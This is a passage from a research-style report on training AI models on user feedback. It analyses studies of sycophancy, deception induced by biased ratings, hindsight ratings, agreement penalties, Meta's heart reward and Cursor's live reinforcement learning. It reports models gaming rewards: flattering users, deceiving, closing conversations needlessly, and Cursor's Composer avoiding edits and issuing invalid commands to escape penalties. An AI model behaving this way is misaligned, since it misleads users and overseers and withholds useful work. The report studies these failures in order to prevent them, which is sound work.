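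Eshuijs and colleagues also examined which features of an answer raised or lowered the simulated users' ratings. Cautious phrases and refusals lowered them. In the therapy and advice settings, suggesting that the user see a professional also lowered ratings, while asking the user questions raised them. A careful answer to the savings question might therefore get a higher rating if it began by asking how long the user could manage without a salary, although it remains to be seen whether real users would respond the same way.

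### Dishonesty beyond the training topic

Biased ratings could also make a model less honest on subjects its users never discussed. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 therapy scenarios and had language models fill them in with different users, producing about 20,000 samples. GPT-4o-mini played the users, some benign and some biased toward harmful choices, and rated the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained Llama in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate the 10,000 best-rated conversations, and KTO used the 10,000 worst-rated conversations as bad examples.

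They then gave the model an unrelated test of deception. The test counts a response as deceptive if its reasoning matches what the model says when asked neutrally but its final answer contradicts that reasoning. The untrained model was deceptive in 26.94% of cases.

| Share of biased users | Deception rate after imitation | Deception rate after KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.93% | 27.93% |
| 10% | 30.51% | 31.10% |
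| 20% | 28.84% | 30.18% |
| 50% | 33.52% | 31.52% |
| 100% | 36.52% | 32.17% |

The fairest comparison is with the run that had no biased users, because training on harmless conversations can also change a model. Compared with that run, training with 10% biased users raised the rate by 2.6 points with imitation and 3.2 with KTO. Compared with the untrained model, the increases were 3.6 and 4.2 points. The rates were lower with 20% biased users than with 10%.

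These effects are small for a test of this size. The reported percentages suggest about 180 questions, so 2.6 points is roughly five answers. If the two sets of answers were independent samples, the margin of error on a difference would be between 9 and 10 points, larger than any increase in the table. Using the same questions each time should narrow the margin somewhat. The overall rise with imitation looks more convincing than any single step. The rise with KTO is harder to interpret because it came from questions that test whether a model deliberately underperforms, while rates in three of the other four categories were lower with 100% biased users than with none.

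Another problem is that the two entries for 0% are identical to two decimal places, both in total and in all five categories of the test. Two different training methods are unlikely to produce that by chance. Probably one run served for both rows or somebody copied the figures, so KTO may have no proper baseline. On a second test, which measures honesty under pressure, 5% biased users reduced the score from about 48 to 44.9 with imitation and 41.4 with KTO. This is consistent with the first test, but the claim that 10% biased users make a model noticeably more deceptive needs stronger evidence than either test provides.

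Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four larger open models, with between 27 and 235 billion parameters, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report also from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Training on conversations that biased users preferred made the models more dishonest under pressure than training on conversations that normal users preferred. The difference was larger with imitation than with KTO. The result makes it less likely that the original finding was specific to one small model, though the users were again simulated.

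Liu and colleagues also tested whether cleaner data would help by mixing different amounts of wrong medical advice into ordinary training examples. Dishonesty fell as the share of bad examples dropped from 50% to 1%, but at 1% it was still about 30 points above the untrained level in one model and 24 in another. Some of that rise may have come from the ordinary examples. The wrong answers were also placed directly in the training data, so the test is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a developer removed biased ratings.

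### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

None of these experiments trained a model on the ratings of real users. The closest test with people that Williams and colleagues cite is by Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate its answers to factual and coding questions. The evaluators were annotators and the stakes were low. The experiment supports the general idea that feedback can train a model to mislead people, but it doesn't show that models learn to target vulnerable users.

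Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that could distort a rehearsal. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found them too wordy and too polite. When GPT-4o played the user, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 15.3% of real people's, and it complained less directly. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), real users pushed back more when an assistant challenged their position. The main simulator, a GPT model, changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request, though another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users. A simulator that reacts too weakly to a challenge could mark down careful answers less than real users do, while one instructed to reward encouragement, as in the therapy setting, could mark them down more.

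Simulated users also differ from people in long conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that with people, more flattery from either side was followed by more from the other in the next turn. This did not happen with simulated users. They flattered the assistant heavily from their first response, and the assistant then flattered them less. A rehearsal could therefore miss an escalation that happens with real users.

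Better simulators may help. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that most such training still uses ordinary assistants told to play a user, although a growing number of studies find them poor substitutes for people. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulated ratings with real ones for 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. Simulators trained for the purpose followed the human ratings more closely than simulators that were only given instructions. A simulator that does well on these tasks could still get the reward gap wrong, because bad maths tutoring rarely pleases a student the way bad financial advice can please a saver.

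The developer can check the gap by giving the simulated users the same pairs of answers that real people rated in the audit. Suppose the audit found a gap of 0.15 in favour of the risky answer and the simulated users show a gap of 0.40. With β at 10, the formula predicts that one round would raise the share of risky answers from 20% to 93% with the simulated users' gap, but only to 53% with the real one. The developer should adjust the simulated users until their gaps match the audit's for each topic and type of user. The developer should then repeat the rehearsal with a different model playing the users, because Eshuijs and colleagues found low agreement between two models that rated the same answers.

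### Runs and measurements

A rehearsal can test whether a known bias is strong enough to change a particular model under a particular training method, how the model changes and whether a safeguard prevents the change. For the savings question, this takes at least four otherwise identical runs. Even with matched gaps, a rehearsal can't show how often harm will occur in the product.

| Simulated users | What the run tests |
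|---|---|
| None gameable | What training does without the bias |
| Some gameable, recognisable from their messages or history | Whether the model singles them out |
| The same share gameable, but not recognisable | Whether the model becomes more encouraging to everyone |
| Some gameable and recognisable, with a safeguard added | Whether the harm falls or changes form |

Each run needs repeating because chance can change the results a good deal. Two of Zhang and colleagues' runs had the same share of validation-seekers, 24.6%, but endorsement of blamed posters who had asked for honesty rose by 13 points in one and 6 in the other. With only one run with a safeguard and one without, the safeguard could appear to halve the rise by chance alone.

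The main measurement is the share of risky answers after every round, calculated separately for gameable users and other users. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 1,000 conversations includes only about 20 with gameable users, so the test set should include many more. The test requests should be new but similar to those in training, and should keep whatever reveals the type of user, such as notes from earlier conversations. Some should ask the assistant to be frank, and some, as in the audit, should come from people who can bear the risk.

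The developer also needs to record what the answers leave out. For each answer about savings, a judge can note whether it mentions the loss of the emergency fund, encourages the purchase or suggests a safer alternative. The judge should not be the model that supplied the ratings, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. Eshuijs and colleagues checked their judge against three human raters on 150 answers. It ranked the answers much as the raters did, but scored those in the therapy and advice settings as less harmful than the raters did. Its scores were therefore better for comparing runs than for deciding whether an answer was safe.

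If the rehearsal produces no harm at the gap the audit found, the developer can increase the gap or the share of gameable users until harm appears. This suggests how wrong the audit would have to be before the training became dangerous.

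## Correcting the ratings before training on them

If an audit or a rehearsal shows that users' ratings favour risky answers, the developer can correct the ratings, collect different ones or stop using them as a reward. Adding safety data and filtering conversations did not reliably prevent harm in the rehearsals by Williams and colleagues. Other remedies change the reward itself, but each addresses only some of the reasons ratings depart from users' interests.

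### Hindsight ratings from simulated outcomes

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to collect hindsight ratings without a long wait. A language model simulates what the user does after reading the answer and what happens next, and the rater sees both before rating the answer.

Their main test simulated an online shop. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had three to choose from. The assistant had a list of each product's price and eight features, some marked as not specified, but the customer could learn about the features only by asking. The customer then bought one product or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. If the product had the feature, the score was the lowest price for a product with that feature divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,860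 for a television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

A model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and chose the better assistant from each pair of conversations. It chose right after the conversations in one version of the training data, and in the other only after it learned whether the purchase had the required feature. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each task and used them to train assistants with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

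After reinforcement learning on the immediate comparisons, the smaller assistant's ratings averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But its customers' average score was −0.71, which means at least 71% bought something unsuitable. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When it was trained on hindsight comparisons instead, its customers' average score was 0.18. Hindsight also improved customers' results in tests with restaurant recommendations and online courses.

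Hindsight helps because a false claim about a television raises the customer's expectations without improving what they get. For the same reason, the simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said. When the researchers used the assistant's own small model to simulate outcomes, the average score was still 0.12.

The researchers then had 200 people each make one imaginary purchase in one of ten scenarios, using answers that the 8-billion-parameter assistants had written in advance. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement and then chose whether to keep or return it.

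| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly distinguished the two assistants, although one led people into far worse purchases. This is good evidence that hindsight can correct ratings when the harm comes from false claims that the user can later check. It is less clear how far the result extends, because there were only ten scenarios, all about shopping.

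Savings advice is harder to simulate because the result of buying a share depends on luck, whereas a television's 8K resolution can simply be checked. Suppose the share rises in 60% of simulated futures, and 90% of users approve of the risky answer after a rise and 25% after a fall. The risky answer's average approval is then 64%. If 60% approve of the careful answer either way, the risky answer scores higher even when users rate in hindsight. A thumbs-down also counts the same whether the user lost a week's pay or their home. The developer could score simulated outcomes by the size of the loss instead, but would then have to decide how much weight to give a rare disaster.

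The simulation must also extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that as hindsight ratings cover a longer period, they approach the ratings of someone who knows all the consequences, but the guarantee is weak for short periods. If consequences count for 1% less with each month of delay, the error after a year of hindsight could still be as much as 88% of the maximum. The actual error may be much smaller, but a year of hindsight would miss, for example, the value of an emergency fund to a user who loses their job three years later.

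Hindsight also does little to correct ratings for facts that users never learn. Liang and colleagues report one failure in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer got the right racks and had no reason to complain. The researchers also tried giving raters full information about every product, which real users seldom have.

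### Asking real users later

OpenAI has promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but measuring it takes time and many people don't reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and got follow-up answers from 439 of them (37%) about a year later. These people had agreed to join a study, so ordinary users would probably reply less often. Frequent surveys also annoy people. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), questionnaires accompanied only about 0.5% of video views, partly because they interrupt the user. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low engagement with weekly surveys on a volunteer news service, even though the researchers had tried to keep them short.

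In the savings example, suppose the developer has 400 immediate ratings of each answer and 37% of the raters reply a month later. That gives 148 replies for each answer, with a margin of error of about 0.11, barely smaller than the hindsight gap of 0.12. If the developer waited a year for replies, it might have replaced the model by then.

Statistical corrections can help when the people who give feedback differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024) describes a recommendation system that predicts who will submit a survey and uses the predictions to adjust what it learns from the answers. In live trials, this reduced the rate at which surveyed users reported inappropriate content by 3.5%. But this kind of correction depends on information that distinguishes the two groups, and someone who loses their savings and stops using the assistant may leave no sign of why.

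A developer can get more from a small number of survey replies by training a model to predict how everyone else would reply. Social media and video platforms already do this with satisfaction surveys. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that multiple platforms found at least one such model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, although some surveys did not work and there was no clear public evidence for this. An AI company could predict which conversations users will regret, but it would need to collect new replies as its assistant's answers changed.

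The survey should ask what the user did, since people don't always follow advice. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. A general question about satisfaction could also miss the harm. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants who used a sycophantic AI became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. The gap between those two inclinations was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for participants who used a neutral AI. The sycophantic AI still had an advantage after three weeks, so a survey about savings should ask whether the user bought the share, what happened and whether they would want the same advice again.

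### Raters who did not ask the question

If users prefer answers that agree with them, a developer could have other people rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the people who asked the questions produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people. Someone who asks about a share they expect to rise may prefer an answer that agrees because they think it is right, and a stranger is less likely to hold the same opinion. But Shapira and colleagues note that raters may also favour agreement because it seems kinder, even if they don't hold the user's belief, and using strangers would not remove that bias.

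No published study appears to have tested the conjecture directly. The closest evidence, from the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, is inconclusive. Crowdworkers playing the part of a user preferred agreeable answers slightly more strongly than Chatbot Arena's visitors, who were real users, did. But the two datasets also differ in their topics, how often the user was wrong, and how receptive users were to disagreement. A better test would show the same pairs of answers to the people who asked the questions and to strangers, and compare the two reward gaps.

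Independent raters may still miss the problem. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, once by default, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Both roles gave more comfort than the default, but the friend endorsed the poster's interpretation of events more and offered fewer alternatives, while the therapist did the opposite. Outside raters without clinical training found the roles similarly helpful and desirable. By majority vote, they detected only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained annotators had both identified.

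Strangers also know less about the user. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels of the emotions in posts with the writers' own labels and found little agreement, with kappas from 0 to 0.45. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a rater's own state can also distort preferences in ways unrelated to whether the answer agrees with the user. For the savings question, an independent financial expert would be a better judge than a stranger, but would cost more and need to know the user's income and debts.

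### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also propose leaving the ratings as they are and subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing this agreement.

As before, each of the starting model's answers has a weight of exp(β × reward). Let m₁ be the average weight of its agreeing answers and m₀ that of its correcting answers. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁ ÷ m₀. A penalty of λ divides m₁ by exp(β × λ), so the odds stay the same when exp(β × λ) = m₁ ÷ m₀. Taking logarithms gives

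λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ ÷ m₀)).

The max sets the penalty to zero when training would already make agreement less common. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, m₁ ÷ m₀ is exp(β × reward gap), so the penalty equals the reward gap. Applying the same rule to risky answers in the savings example gives a penalty of 0.15 for any β.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. The penalty lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training can still favour clearer or better-written ones. The model therefore still learns much of what it would have learned from the ratings, but the penalty doesn't reduce agreement below its starting level. If the starting model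 gives the risky answer 20% of the time, the new model will too. With β at 10, doubling the penalty to 0.30 would reduce the share to 5%.

When scores vary, the penalty depends on the optimisation pressure, β. In the earlier example, where one risky answer in twenty was unusually charming, careful answers scored slightly higher on average, but the penalty is still 0.08 when β is 10 and 0.20 when β is 20. The penalty controls how often the model gives risky answers but not how persuasive they are. When β is 10, risky answers stay at 20% of all answers, but the charming version grows from 5% of those risky answers to 74%.

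Calculating a separate penalty for every request would take a lot of computation and might not work on new requests, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement constant. With a single penalty, the targeting of particular users could go unnoticed. In the earlier example where one user in ten strongly preferred risky answers, training barely changed the overall share, so a single penalty would be close to zero and hardly protect that group.

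Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. It remains unclear whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of user feedback than a cruder one.

### Detecting agreement and risk

The penalty requires a detector for answers that agree with the user and a way to tell when the user is wrong. Existing detectors are fairly good on ordinary answers. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built, which considers whether the user's claim is valid, matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. But people don't fully agree on what a detector should flag. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three people labelled 48 conversations using a written rubric, and pairs of them gave the same verdict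 86% of the time (an alpha of 0.67, on the same scale as kappa).

Another method doesn't require the developer to know who is right. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how a model judges an action or opinion when it is attributed to an unnamed person and when the user describes it as their own. A more favourable verdict for the user suggests sycophancy. The comparison would not detect bad advice that the model gives to everyone.

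Training can also favor the risky answers that a detector misses. Suppose a detector never flags careful answers and catches all risky answers except one subtle kind, which makes up 10% of them. With β at 10 and both the reward gap and the penalty at 0.15, the penalty cancels the gap for the answers the detector catches. The odds of a subtle risky answer relative to a careful one still grow by a factor of 4.48 each round.

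| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are risky | 20% | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Answers the detector flags as risky | 18% | 17% | 13% | 6% |

A developer who relied on the detector would think the assistant was improving. To avoid this, people should regularly check a sample of the answers the detector passed and judge the final model using a method not used in training.

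A detector of risky advice would be harder to build than a detector of agreement. It is usually clear from the conversation whether an answer agrees with the user, although selective framing can obscure this. Whether advice is too risky depends on the user's savings, the chance of rare events and what the answer leaves out. Telling someone to buy $5,000 of a share may be reasonable if they have $200,000 in the bank and reckless if they have $6,000. The harm also comes later, so there may be no correct label for training the detector. Expert judgements are the best substitute, but experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

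### Scoring answers by written principles

A developer can replace users' ratings instead of correcting them, by having experts write principles for a good answer and using a language model to score answers against those principles. This removes the influence of users' hopes and moods. For the savings question, the principles might require the assistant to find out whether the user has other savings, explain what could go wrong and suggest an amount the user could afford to lose.

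The study by Chi and colleagues shows why specific principles help. Their rubric lists nine behaviours, three of which concern endorsing the user's view. A judge decides whether each behaviour is present and then rates its strength. Two AI judges using the rubric substantially agreed with the clinically trained raters. A single rating for how supportive an answer feels would not separate comfort from endorsement. The two were almost unrelated across the answers (a correlation of 0.04), so a developer who scored them separately could reward comfort without also rewarding endorsement.

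Vaguer principles can reintroduce the bias. For their training experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rules for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views, and the rules for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. Models trained on the supportiveness rules agreed inappropriately 6 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite rules, about twice the average difference for all the values tested. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, but developers should still test grading rules on pairs of risky and careful answers before using them.

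Experts also need to write and update rubrics for each subject, and training can teach a model to satisfy a rubric without giving better advice. If a rubric gives a point for mentioning risk, the model may add the same warning to every answer. A rubric therefore needs to mark down unnecessary warnings as well as missing ones.

### Using ratings only to find problems

A developer can also keep ratings out of the reward and use them to decide what to investigate. A cluster of thumbs-down ratings on budgeting answers might lead a reviewer to discover that the assistant gets a tax rule wrong. Experts could then write better answers for training, along with tests to check that the problem doesn't return. The model would never gain reward just because users liked an answer, so even a large reward gap would not directly push it toward risky advice.

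This is slower than training on ratings, and the developer loses much of what millions of users could teach the model about their individual preferences. The ratings can still influence the model by affecting which problems reviewers notice. If reviewers read only the complaints, they will find needless refusals and rude answers but miss bad advice that users enjoyed. Over time, they might remove every kind of caution that annoys people and leave the flattery in place. Reviewers therefore need to read some highly rated conversations too, especially about money, health and relationships.

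### The objection that this is paternalistic

All these remedies can override what users say they like. A user may understand the risk and still want to take it, and an expert's rubric could reflect the expert's own caution or the company's fear of lawsuits. The resulting assistant might lecture people and refuse to help with reasonable plans. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) found that some chatbot feedback annoyed users and reduced engagement, and that some people enjoyed a "sassy" tone that others found rude or condescending.

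Ratings contain useful evidence against unnecessary correction. In all three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preferred answer was less likely than the other answer to wrongly push back against the user, by 4.1 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, 2.5 among the crowdworkers and 0.7 in Community Alignment. Penalizing all agreement would discard this evidence, but penalizing agreement only when the user is wrong would keep most of it, if the detector could tell when the user is wrong.

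Immediate ratings don't always reflect what users want. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale, in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI, but warns that people may prefer something else in actual conversations. Hindsight ratings also rely on the user's own judgement, only later. In the shopping experiment, the buyers themselves changed their ratings after they learned what they had bought.

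But this reply assumes that the later judgement is the better one, and an assistant can change what its users want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if the assistant showed them to him. Bob values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If he rates each step as it happens, influencing him produces a positive total only after three steps, when it reaches +100. If he rates everything at the end, the total is positive after just one step, because by then he approves of having been influenced.

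Hindsight ratings have the same weakness. If an assistant persuaded a user that serious investors shrug off big losses, the user might still approve of its advice after losing their savings. Simulating the loss would not prevent this if the rater had read the conversation and been persuaded by it. A rater who learned only the user's circumstances and the outcome would be harder to influence, but might not share the user's values.

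Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Using only the original preferences can stop people from changing their minds, and choosing a set of "correct" preferences requires a moral judgement. One of the most cautious rules allows the assistant to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no assistant. In Bob's case, the assistant can satisfy this rule only by doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

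Leaving ratings uncorrected also favours one set of preferences, those the user has just after reading the answer, so the objection that correcting ratings is paternalistic doesn't show that developers should leave them uncorrected. The objection is stronger against assistants that withhold help. An assistant can explain why an emergency fund shouldn't go into one company's shares and still tell a user who has understood the warning how to buy them. Developers can reward this by scoring whether the user got the relevant facts separately from whether they took the advice.

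## Training on the reactions of live users

A developer that trains on users' reactions, corrected or not, has to choose which reactions count and how much weight to give them relative to its other rewards. Meta and Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, have both described the results of doing this with live users. Meta's assistant became warmer but scored lower for helpfulness, while Cursor's coding model began to avoid risky changes to code.

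### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Users of Meta's assistant can react to a message with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. To choose among these signals, Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for differences such as how many requests they had sent. When a user's share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

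The researchers chose hearts because of this link, and because hearts are clearly positive and common enough to train on. But users who like the assistant from the start may both give hearts and come back, so earning more hearts won't necessarily make anyone return. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with affirming advice also showed that returning doesn't mean a user has benefited.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get one. An answer without a heart counted as a negative example, even if the user had found it useful but not reacted. The reward model scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

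They then checked the reward model against past A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version of the assistant and the developer compares their behaviour with that of other users. Across ten versions, the reward model's average score for a version's answers to a fixed set of 10,000 requests had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. None of these versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the result is weaker evidence about one that has been.

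In the main experiment, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and gave each to randomly chosen users. The training always gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on heart reactions differed between versions.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
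| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Live messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, so it predicted the direction of the change and roughly its size. The live gains are small in absolute terms. Users gave about 1,000 hearts per million messages without the heart reward, 1,100 with the moderate weight and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The reported margin of error puts the moderate gain between about 1% and 19%, but this range assumes that every message is independent. Since one user can give many hearts, the true range is probably wider. The moderate gain could therefore be due to chance, though the aggressive version's 28% gain is much less likely to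 be.

Only differences between scores are meaningful on this kind of scale, so the 4% and 16% losses in helpfulness that Han and colleagues report aren't meaningful as percentages. The aggressive version's loss of 0.25 suggests that annotators would prefer the original model's answer to that version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. Safety violations rose by a similar amount at both weights, so the figures don't show that safety steadily worsens as hearts are given more weight. Still, the paper's summary that helpfulness and safety were maintained is too favorable to the aggressive version.

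### Cheerfulness and farewells

Training on hearts mostly changed the assistant's tone. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. In relationship support, approval may be a poor guide to users' interests, given what Sharma and colleagues found about conversations on relationships.

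The assistant also learned to say goodbye too often. People tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The aggressive version began closing conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues also describe a heart-trained model answering a greeting with a farewell.

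Even such a small difference in hearts could matter. If 0.2% of farewells and 0.1% of other messages get a heart, the reward gap is only 0.001. In the formula for reinforcement learning, with β at 10, that gap would raise the odds of a farewell by just 1% per round. The effect could be larger in Meta's training, which selected the best of four drafts, because even a tiny lead could decide which one the model learned from.

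Han and colleagues reported no visible reward gaming by the moderate version, but its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. Counting a suspicious phrase can therefore reveal a change that people miss when they read sample conversations.

Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a question about half as often as the original. The simulated users studied by Eshuijs and colleagues, by contrast, rewarded questions. Many of the missing questions were probably routine offers of further help, so losing them may do no harm. But to answer carefully about savings, an assistant often needs to ask about the user's income and other savings.

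### Whether a safety reward protects careful advice

Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove the examples that had biased their reward model against proper refusals, but the bias barely shrank. One likely reason is that removing harmful answers that received hearts doesn't add the hearts missing from proper refusals. The researchers left most of the data unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

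This arrangement does little to protect careful advice about savings. Annotators labelled the safety reward model's training data for safety violations, and the data centred on requests meant to draw out harmful answers. A user who asks about buying a share has no harmful intent, and an answer that recommends the purchase may break no safety rule. In that case, the safety model would probably not score the risky answer lower than the careful one.

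Meta also used the safety reward only on requests designed to provoke violations, and the heart reward only on requests from live traffic. A question about savings from live traffic would therefore get a score for hearts but not for safety. The model might still be somewhat cautious because of its safety training, but the reward for that question would not require caution.

The helpfulness reward could do more, since annotators can prefer sound advice even when no rule is at stake. Whether it does depends on the weights. Suppose a developer scores every answer on all three rewards, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Users favour the risky answer by 0.15, annotators favour the careful one by 0.05, and the safety scores are equal. With Meta's weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and a weight of w on users' reactions, the risky answer's overall advantage is

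0.15 × w − 0.7 × 0.05.

This is −0.02 when w is 0.1 and +0.01 when w is 0.3, and it changes sign at about 0.23. Among the users in the earlier example who preferred risky answers by 0.30, it changes sign at 0.12. A weight between 0.12 and about 0.23 is therefore safe on average but still rewards bad advice to the users who most want it.

Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted sum with a constraint, so that hearts count only if an answer's helpfulness score is high enough. This would probably stop unnecessary farewells, which annotators would mark down heavily. It would protect the savings only if the threshold fell between the two answers' scores. If annotators gave the careful answer 0.75 and the risky one 0.70, both would pass a threshold of 0.60, and hearts alone would decide between them.

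The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers thought it was useful mainly for tone and style. They still recommend it as one of several checks to avoid releasing a new version that users would like less. However, a version could fail that check because of an improvement, such as giving more warnings that users don't welcome.

### Coding models that learn every few hours

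Cursor trains on what programmers do with a model's output. Its Tab model suggests the next change while someone is typing, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

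0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore favours a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%, so the developer's choice of rewards determines how cautious the model is. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

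Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, edits files and runs commands. Cursor updates it from live use, according to a post that Daily Dose of DS, a data science publication, dates to March 2026. Programmers work with the current version, the company turns their responses into rewards, and it releases an updated version if that version passes a set of tests. The cycle can take as little as five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They give no margins of error.

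Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making edits that were likely to go wrong, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Under Tab's reward values, for example, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, while a question that counts as doing nothing gets 0. Questions are useful when a request is unclear, but a quirk in Cursor's reward meant that the incentive to put off editing never reversed. Editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

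This case shows that live feedback can also teach too much caution. Here the reward itself encouraged avoidance, whereas in the hot stove effect early losses cause it. A similar reward could make an assistant keep asking about a user's savings without ever giving an opinion. To prevent this, the developer has to penalize unnecessary questions and refusals, but not so heavily that the assistant guesses instead.

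Cursor had earlier discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. A chat assistant could develop a similar fault if its developer discarded every conversation without a rating, because answers that made unhappy users leave before rating would not lower its score.

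Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain in live training than in simulated training, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, and Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour. The argument is less convincing for a security hole that nobody finds for a year, because the edit that created it stays in the code and counts as a success. It is even less convincing for savings advice.

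### Learning from grateful customers

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues that a model that kept updating on its own conversations would improve far more than one trained on a fixed dataset, but its experiments used fixed data. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested repeated updates in 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year. Two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, worked on 30 tasks a day for simulated users and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

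In one setting, the model shopped for a user who knew whether the purchase was right, and a separate model judged success from the user's reaction. One version of this judge mistook polite remarks such as "thanks for trying" for signs of success. Three of the five runs trained with it collapsed after the first night's training. An improved judge ignored any reaction that didn't give a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to a model trained on true outcomes. By day 60, they had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work, apparently because so few reactions were clear enough to learn from.

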